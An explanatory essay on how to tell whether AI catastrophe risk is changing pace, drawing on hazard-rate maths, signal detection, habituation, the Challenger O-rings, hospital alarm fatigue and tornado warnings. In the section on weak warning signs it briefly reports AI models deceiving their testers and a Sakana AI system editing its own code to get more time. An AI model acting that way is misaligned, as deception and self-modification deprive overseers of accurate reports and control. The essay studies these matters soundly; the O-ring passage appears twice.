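# Detecting a Change in the Rate of AI Risk When Danger Is a Constant Background

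## What it means for the rate of a danger to change

For years researchers, executives and public figures, including some who build AI systems, have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Because these warnings are constant, people learn little from another one about whether the danger is greater this year than last. Finding that out requires a definition of how large a danger is, something to measure, and a past period to compare with. The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding did not show how much the risk had changed, if at all.

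### Four meanings of "rising risk"

Someone who says that AI risk is rising may mean any of four things. The *level* of a danger is how likely the harm is over a given period, such as the coming year. Its *direction* is whether that likelihood is rising, falling or staying the same. A *change of pace* is a change in how fast the likelihood rises or falls. If a danger used to double every two years and now doubles every year, its pace has changed but its direction is the same. The *volume of warnings* is how many people say that there is danger, and how loudly, which can increase sharply without any change in the other three.

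Two statements by Anthropic staff show how easily the level of a danger can be confused with its rate of change. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told an audience at Oxford that AI might still kill everyone and that the risk "hasn't gone away", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. His remark describes the level of risk, and it would be true whether the danger was growing or shrinking. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), called the risk from present models low. But he worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself, which, in Gaydio's report of his words, "is happening faster than we thought". His statement is reassuring about today's models but not about where things are heading.

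Hubinger's phrase is also vague about the *baseline*, the past period or pace used to judge a change. "Faster than we thought" compares events with a forecast. If the forecast was too low, progress can exceed it without having sped up.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers use it to describe when components fail. If $f(t)$ is the probability density of the failure time and $F(t)$ the probability that the failure has come by time $t$, then IEEE's *Hazard Function* defines the hazard rate as

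$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of having survived so far, and dividing by it supplies the "given that it has not happened yet". Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and from that follows the cumulative risk $P$, the probability that the event happens at some point before $t$:

$$H(t) = \int_0^t h(u)\,du, \qquad P(t) = 1 - e^{-H(t)}.$$

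When $H$ is small, it nearly equals the chance of catastrophe. The gap widens as $H$ grows, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so danger late in the period matters only if none has happened earlier. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of limits on AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

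A hazard rate can change over time. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes the "bathtub curve" of manufactured parts, whose failure rate falls as defective units drop out, stays flat through middle life, and climbs as parts wear out. Engineers can draw this curve because they have observed many parts fail.

### Two dangers with the same quiet start

One imaginary danger has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year. Another has a rate that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year.

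| Year | Constant: hazard rate that year | Constant: cumulative risk | Doubling: hazard rate that year | Doubling: cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 1% | 7.7% | 12.8% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 51.2% | 64.0% |

(These figures treat the yearly percentages as rates and put them through the formula above. Reading them as plain yearly chances, and multiplying the chances of survival, gives 9.6% and 72% at ten years.)

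Now suppose that five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 95.1% under the constant danger and 96.9% under the doubling one, so an observer who began with even odds between the two should now give the doubling danger a 50.5% chance. This is a very small shift, and it is towards the worse case. Ten quiet years favour the constant danger by about 2.5 to 1, but the same observer should still give the doubling danger a 28% chance. If it is the true one, the risk of catastrophe in the eleventh year alone is 64%.

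The yearly doubling is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and the literature on AI risk uses several other shapes. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential economic growth raises it only linearly. In another version, it levels off under a ceiling. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has a single step up at the start of a "time of perils". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a steep rise during the takeoff, the period in which AI comes to speed up its own development. Its baseline puts the chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff at 75%, a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and places three quarters of that hazard in the last three months. The hazard before those months is then about 0.35, which gives a civilization a 71% chance of reaching them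 without a catastrophe. The shape in each model is an assumption, and there is no series of past catastrophes to check it against.

It is also unclear whether faster progress means more danger. Gan divides the hazard in two, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month spent at that level. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability moves, regardless of how long the move takes. If progress doubles in speed, the step hazard per month doubles, but the same rise in capability takes half as long, so the total step hazard is unchanged and the total state hazard shrinks. Considering only these effects, faster progress would be safer. But it also leaves less time for safety research, which in Gan's model builds a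 stock of knowledge that scales down every later hazard. Whether doubling the pace raises the total risk, and by how much, depends on how much a month of that research reduces later hazards, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides terms for judging any kind of warning. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates them with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a day that turns out wet is a *hit*, cycling on a wet day is a *miss*, driving on a dry day is a *false alarm*, and cycling on a dry day is a *correct rejection*. For AI risk, the signal is a real rise in the hazard rate, and the choice is whether to report one.

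Two separate properties of the observer determine how often each outcome occurs. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, call them *sensitivity* and the *criterion*. Sensitivity is how much the evidence differs between cases where the signal is present and cases where it is absent. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the observer says yes. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms, while only better sensitivity brings more hits without more false alarms. A count of hits alone is therefore a poor measure of an observer. Someone who reports fewer real dangers than before may have become worse at telling them from noise, or may be demanding stronger evidence, and one has to look at the false alarms to know which.

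The *base rate*, how often the signal occurs, matters just as much. Suppose the hazard rate speeds up in one quarter out of twenty, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those quarters but also in 10% of the others. Over 200 quarters it produces 9 hits and 19 false alarms. About two in three alarms are false, so people will accuse the monitor of crying wolf even though it catches nearly every real change. A hit can also come too late to be useful, since some time always passes between the change and the alarm.

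An experimenter in a laboratory knows which trials contained the signal and can score every answer. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because none has happened yet and the first might leave no one able to learn from it. So people watch a *proxy*, something measurable that they expect to change with the risk, such as the number of AI incidents or models' scores on capability tests.

Regulators would face the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month. Gan sets out what a regulator would have to observe under various rules. For most rules this is something visible, such as how a company divides its computing power, but for the cap it is the hazard itself, "as assessed by third parties". Those assessors would have only proxies to work from, and a proxy normally captures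 just one ingredient of the danger. In Gan's model, capability raises the hazard and safety knowledge lowers it, so a measure of capability alone would miss the effect of safety knowledge.

### How the warnings became a background

Warnings about machine intelligence are about as old as the computer. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, recalls a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The warnings reached a mass audience in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google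 to speak freely about the danger. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%, as Bove (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

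After that the warnings came regularly. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in September 2025. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with the words "the world is in peril", and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Senators of both parties repeated the warning within days. Forlini (2026), who covers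 AI for *Fortune*, opened a column on Coxon's post with "Another day, another doomsday AI post".

The volume of warnings had jumped. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts roughly 1 million views for Sharma's post in its first two days and more than 100 million for Coxon's within days, and finds no obvious difference in the argument. The danger is unlikely to have grown a hundredfold in the seven months between the posts. Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had turned against data centers in the meantime, and that beliefs can spread in a cascade, where a claim gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a newsletter from the same weeks, describes people admitting to a fear they already had, which would also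 raise the volume of warnings without any new danger.

The content of the warnings deserves more attention than how widely they spread, because the people giving them see models that the public does not. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says this access makes it reckless to ignore the warnings, but concedes that they are "impossible to validate or appraise". It interprets them as warnings about pace, saying that AI keeps improving faster than its makers thought possible and that no one is describing an imminent threat.

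The risk estimates people quote are not enough to show whether the hazard rate has changed. Nolan remarks that Hubinger's figure is close to the one from the 2022 survey, but this similarity doesn't show that the rate has stayed the same, because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Nolan gives the survey's without a time limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is a hazard rate of about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over a century is about 0.1% a year. A ten-year figure also doesn't specify how the rate changes within the decade. Hubinger's 10% is consistent with a steady rate of about 1% a year, or with a rate that starts at 0.01%, doubles annually and passes 5% in the tenth year. Only the second is consistent with his view that present models pose little risk.

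Warnings can be counted in the data on danger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classifies Coxon's resignation as an "AI Hazard" while noting that no harm had occurred. An AI system wrote the classification. Anyone who adds up the hazards in that database will include Coxon's warning as one of them.

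### From a change in danger to a response

A real rise in the hazard rate leads to action only after several steps, and if the hazard doubles yearly, a year's delay at any step means acting at twice the danger. First, people have to notice something new in a message they have heard for years. Then someone has to raise an alarm, at the risk of being wrong, and others have to take it seriously. They will weigh it against their prior estimate of the danger, which a long period without incident may have kept too low. They can use a statistical test to check whether recent data depart from the baseline by more than chance would explain, but the data come from a proxy, which has to track the risk. The last step is a trigger, a rule agreed in advance that obliges somebody to act. It can fire when a quantity passes a fixed value or when the quantity starts to change faster than before.

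## How people and institutions get used to danger

A warning about a real rise in danger does little good if people have stopped paying attention to warnings. Psychologists call this process *habituation*. A response weakens when a stimulus keeps recurring without consequence. Someone who moves in beside a railway wakes when the first few trains pass, but within weeks sleeps through the noise.

Habituation needs no reasoning, and biologists even study it in plants. *Learning in Plants*, on the mimosa, lists its main features. A response fades fastest when the stimulus is frequent and weak. It recovers if the stimulus is absent for long enough, and a strong new stimulus can also restore it. Habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar ones (*generalization*). *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* reports that after several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response fades faster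 or further than before.

### Learning to ignore a warning

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report two experiments on how people get used to computer security warnings. In one, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Every day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in colour, symbol or animation between showings. Participants' eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. The changing warnings held attention better.

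The other experiment measured what people did. For three working weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an online store that the researchers had built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or to record them through the microphone at any time. All the apps were harmless, so ignoring a warning did no damage to the phone. At first, participants refused 87% of the dangerous requests. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those who saw changing designs refused 76%.

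In the researchers' statistical model, each warning of the fixed design cut the odds of refusing a dangerous app by only about 2.7%, but an average participant saw about 71 warnings. 71 such cuts reduce the odds by 85%, close to the observed fall in the refusal rate from 87% to 55%.

The changing design altered how the warning looked but not the danger, so participants were responding to novelty. Renewed attention to warnings about AI could likewise come from a new messenger or format, without any new danger. People may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a warning about something new because it looks so much like the old ones.

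In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether getting used to routine notices carries over to security warnings. They asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. A single security warning appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. About half of the participants were in the later group, and they had to dismiss a routine notice about their score after each of the first 14 pictures. When the warning closely resembled the score notices, about 25% of the people who saw it at the start clicked through it, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 notices. Warnings that looked quite different from the notices showed no such change. To check for tiredness, the study showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they reacted to it no faster late in the task than at the start.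 A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reported two field experiments and found that giving warnings a different appearance or a different way of responding reduces the carry-over.

People could likewise become less attentive to a finding that AI progress has changed pace if it reached them as one more open letter or resignation post. This extrapolates from experiments that used pop-ups and lasted between a few minutes and three weeks. Habituation also cannot explain why Coxon's resignation post spread so much further than Sharma's earlier one.

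### A baseline that moves

People judge what they see against what they are used to, and what they are used to changes. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in 1995 as "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there, so the next generation started from a smaller baseline. Over several careers, a species could nearly vanish without anyone recording a large decline. To correct for this, Pauly recommended using old anecdotes, such as one about a fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by the bluefin tuna tangling in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

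People's sense of what is normal can also shift well within one career. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) matched 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States with local temperatures and counted how often people mentioned the weather. People commented on unusual cold at first, but stopped where it had recurred for more than five years. Humid heat lost its novelty even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People treated the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier as normal.

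To check whether people had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted to them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on the extremes but continued to suffer from them. The team then applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a century of high emissions. The warming is very large against a fixed baseline, but against the moving one a typical year seems only slightly warm, and about a quarter of years seem cooler than normal.

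If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare today with an average centred five years back, today always seems 0.25°C too warm, however far the warming has gone. If the rate of warming then doubles, the apparent excess rises to 0.5°C over the next eight years and stays there. People whose baseline moves like this therefore barely notice the level of a danger, but they have a few years to notice a change in its rate before the new rate seems normal. Nobody has measured how long the equivalent period is for AI. A formal trigger can avoid the problem by fixing its baseline in writing.

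### Gradual trends and borderline cases

How a trend is presented also affects how much change people perceive. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) compared two ways of showing the climate history of a fictional town. Some participants saw a graph of winter temperatures, while others saw only whether the local lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong in both. Across a series of experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher. *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that they also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

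In a follow-up, about 400 people looked for a *changepoint*, a moment when the pattern shifted. Those shown the yes/no data were more likely to see one, and agreed more about when it happened. But the underlying trend was gradual, and Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion". This is a mixed result for anyone trying to tell whether a danger has changed pace. The yes/no data made people notice a trend they might otherwise have dismissed, but also made them see a sudden break in it. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a lower criterion than better sensitivity.

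What people count as a threat can also change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots grew rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers offered them money to stay consistent. Likewise, when threatening faces grew rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening.

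If AI is becoming more dangerous, the reverse case, in which the thing people are looking for becomes more common, is more relevant. Only one of the seven studies by Levari and colleagues tested it. That study had 22 participants, and those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. Levari and colleagues did not test threatening faces in this direction. It is reasonable to suspect that as worrying AI behaviour becomes common, people will accept borderline cases that would once have alarmed them, but a small experiment on colours is weak evidence for this. It also gives no reason to expect people to accept obvious cases, because the shift occurred among ambiguous colours.

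The effect also depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with rare blue dots, but told participants whether each answer was right. These participants called fewer borderline dots blue, the opposite of the original result. A likely reason is that feedback showed them how many of their mistakes were false alarms. Nobody can get such feedback on a judgement about AI catastrophe, so the conditions for making one are closer to those of the original experiment.

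### Normalization of deviance

An institution can get used to danger even while its staff examine that danger closely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's segmented booster rockets against hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would never damage the rings.

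Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of one ring. Engineers ran tests in which a ring with deeper damage still held, and concluded that the joint had a margin of safety. Damage became frequent from 1984. In January 1985, after unusually cold weather, gas got past the first ring in two joints, and the engineers reasoned that the second ring would serve as a backup. That spring, the first ring in one joint failed and gas damaged the second as well. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

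Vaughan calls this *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal. She repeatedly found the same sequence. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged that the risk had risen, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then counted in favour of the next launch. Nobody had to hide anything or break a rule. The signals also looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight, since many flights came back with no damage.

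The formal reviews before Challenger shifted the baseline by comparing new damage with damage that earlier flights had survived. Each step was small by that comparison, and reviewers lost sight of the original requirement of no damage. But Challenger is a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept many small deviations that never hurt anyone, so we cannot infer from this case how often normalization ends badly.

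### When warning signs first appear in weak form

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think society gets used to AI's warning signs in a similar way. On the book's website, they describe the *Lemoine Effect*, named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each alarm about AI but does so too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. Once the technology has improved, people already consider the worry foolish, so it is hard to raise again.

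Yudkowsky and Soares describe events of the kind that people used to say would serve as warnings. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceiving the researchers testing them, and a system from the company Sakana AI that tried to edit its own code to get more time for its task. The systems involved were too weak to threaten anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a bright red line with a dull reddish-brown one in front of it, which companies and governments get used to crossing.

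The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). He recalled that in 2010 it seemed easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to its users to reach its goals, or hack its way out of a test environment. By 2024 AI systems had done such things, but clumsily and with mundane explanations, and few people minded. Alexander argued that such behaviour stops seeming scary once a real AI has done it, rather than that people ignore something that still scares them.

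A lake either freezes or it doesn't, so a winter without ice is a clear signal. "An AI deceived its users" is a less clear signal, though it also sounds like a yes/no event. It covers everything from a chatbot playing a role to a deliberate plan, and the mild cases come first.

People may well have been right to dismiss the mild cases, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept. But it would be a mistake to dismiss a much stronger system on the same grounds without looking again. Whether people generally do this is an empirical question, which both essays answer with examples. The Lemoine effect is a claim about "all alarms over AI technology", and a few alarms that faded are weak evidence for a claim that broad. At least one early alarm did come back. Computers could do very little when Turing gave his warning, but by 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were giving a similar one.

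### Public concern and public behaviour

There is little survey evidence that the public has become numb to talk of AI catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments at the University of Zurich with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Present harms such as bias and job losses remained the greater worry, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

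The headlines had an effect, so people were not completely habituated. But the experiments measured responses within a survey and did not follow the same people through months of repeated headlines, so they could have missed a slower decline. Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, not whether people get used to warnings.

Polls collected in SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) also show concern holding up. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026, through years of constant warnings. A poll for *Politico* in the week after Coxon's resignation found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, and that 48% favoured a pause in development, against 31% who wanted it to carry on. The essay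 attributes a rise in concern to that month's warnings. However, the earlier poll it cites, from October 2025, asked how *likely* AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, so the ten-point difference may come from the wording.

Stated concern is also a poor guide to behaviour. At the end of the phone experiment, participants rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.03 out of 7, and about the safe ones at 1.97. Yet by then, those who saw the fixed warning design were installing nearly half of the dangerous apps.

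SmarterArticles argues that the same gap exists for AI, with a public that agrees it may die and does nothing about it. Its evidence is a London march of about 300 people, which the organisers called the largest protest yet on AI safety, and a Gallup survey of national worries in which AI does not appear. The march took place in February 2026 and the survey in March, so neither can show how people reacted to the warnings of September. Gallup also left AI off its list of topics, so respondents could not choose it. The essay does record a verbal response from people with more power to act. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately pacing the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

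Habituation is a decline in response as warnings repeat, so even a very small public response need not be a sign of it. Detecting habituation would require measuring the same behaviour at several dates. The essay's only evidence of how protests have changed over time is a remark by Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, one of the groups behind the march. He says every protest has been bigger than the last.

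## False alarms and the cost of raising an alarm

Habituation weakens people's response to anything that keeps recurring, including alarms. False alarms also give people a good reason to ignore the next alarm, because a system that is usually wrong is probably wrong this time too. If the danger then grows, the warning will come from a system that people have reasonably learned to discount.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

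Intensive care monitors track each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false, and that 150 to 400 sound per patient per day, or one every four to ten minutes. Other alarms are accurate but unimportant, as when a patient's oxygen reading dips for a moment. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms require someone to intervene to stop the patient getting worse.

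*Alarm fatigue* means responding to alarms more slowly or less often after many false or unimportant ones. Nurses with alarm fatigue let alarms ring, or turn them off when they shouldn't. The US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to it, and in 2014 the Commission made safer alarm systems a national goal. Researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, so studies of it do not all measure the same thing (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*).

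Nurses report more fatigue when a larger share of their alarms needs no action. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses averaged 27.6 on a fatigue scale when that share was below 30%, 31.2 when it was 30% to 50%, and 35.4 when it was above 70%.

Response times show a smaller effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. They slowed down as alarms became more frequent, but it took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the response to a high-severity alarm. For low-severity alarms, about five extra an hour were enough. Staff seem to have protected their response to the serious alarms and let the others wait. (Confirming an alarm is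 not the same as treating the patient, and the study measured the number of alarms rather than how often they were right.)

Staff could do this because the monitors grade alarms by severity. Warnings about AI have no agreed severity grades, so a resignation post and a measured change in the pace of progress can look equally serious, or equally easy to ignore.

Hospitals have had some success in reducing useless alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed the research and found that programmes combining several measures were associated with fewer of them, though a combined programme can't show which measure was responsible. In signal detection terms, the common measures either raise the criterion or improve sensitivity. Widening the range of readings that a monitor tolerates raises the criterion, which removes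 false alarms but risks missing a patient in trouble. Replacing worn electrodes improves sensitivity by giving a cleaner signal, without adding that risk.

### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is a loss of trust in warnings after false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reviews laboratory experiments in which people respond to an alarm in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. Tornado warnings in the United States allow a test outside the laboratory, because about three in four are false and every warning tells people to take shelter immediately.

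Evidence from field studies is mixed on whether false alarms do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas of the United States with different *false alarm ratios*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Tornadoes killed more people where the ratio was higher, even after allowing for tornado strength and the length of advance warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But the study used deaths as a stand-in for behaviour and did not observe whether people ignored warnings.

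In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a real tornado warning about what they had done in response. Each additional percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action, so a ratio ten points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds. But the ratio did not predict how common respondents thought false alarms were. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. It is therefore unclear how the ratio could have influenced what people did. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

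Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Participants guessed that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false, when the true average was about 87%. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to follow the next warning, and 44% that it made them more critical of it, so some people agreed with both.

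One weakness of these surveys is that the actual false alarm ratio varied little, which makes a real effect harder to find. Counties had averaged about 13 warnings in five years, and for some 30% of participants every local warning had been false. Still, the estimates leaned slightly towards more action where false alarms were more common, so the surveys did not just find a weaker version of Trainor and colleagues' result.

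Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, suggest that complacency may be the wrong explanation when people do not take shelter. They interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on a single day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Most of those killed had lived in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The sample is small and cannot include accounts from the people who died.

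The studies do not rule out a moderate cry-wolf effect. They are evidence against the idea that people count false alarms and stop listening after too many, because neither survey found people who knew the count. People may respond differently to a single unreliable siren. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, a resident told Nautilus that after many false alarms she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Another resident drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded.

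How much a false alarm damages trust may depend on why people think the warning was wrong. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a few mentioned lies. A larger group described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. Forecasters count both as the same error, but only a warning given without good reason is grounds for distrusting whoever gave it.

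### What the number of alarms can show

Even listeners who never tired of alarms would learn little from counting them when the danger is rare. Suppose that a danger is present on 1% of days, and that a warning system sounds an alarm on 90% of the dangerous days and 10% of the safe ones. Then

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.108,$$

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.009}{0.108} \approx 0.083.$$

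The system raises an alarm on 10.8% of days, and 8.3% of its alarms are correct. Its false alarm ratio is high, about 92%, because safe days are so common.

If the danger doubles, it is present on 2% of days. The table also shows a better alarm system, which sounds on only 1% of safe days.

| | Danger on 1% of days | Danger on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Original system: days with an alarm | 10.8% | 11.6% |
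| Original system: alarms that are right | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| Better system: days with an alarm | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Better system: alarms that are right | 47.6% | 64.7% |

When the danger doubles, the original system's alarms become only 7% more frequent. Someone counting alarms each day would need about 6,000 days, more than sixteen years, before the increase reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With the better system, it would take about two and a half years. Catching every dangerous day instead of 90% of them would hardly help, because almost all the noise comes from safe days.

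When the danger doubles, the share of alarms that are right nearly doubles in the original system. Measuring that share requires checking afterwards which alarms were right, as forecasters do when they look for a tornado's track. Nobody can yet do this for AI catastrophe, which is another reason the number of warnings is a poor guide to the hazard rate. If people often issue such warnings in safe periods, the number would barely change when the danger doubled.

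### When a warning is worth its cost

A system that is wrong 11 times for every time it is right may still be worth having. Let $p$ be the chance that the harm is really coming, $L$ the loss if it comes, $e$ the share of that loss that a warning would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the warning, including the precautions people take. The warning is worth giving when

$$p\,e\,L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

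Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, the group behind the 2022 survey of researchers, makes this case using the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. In the formula, $L = 100C$ and $e = 1$, so a warning is worth giving whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. Grace points out that the boy in the original story was lying, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who honestly warns of something that turns out fine. By that standard, nobody could warn of an unlikely disaster without risking disgrace.

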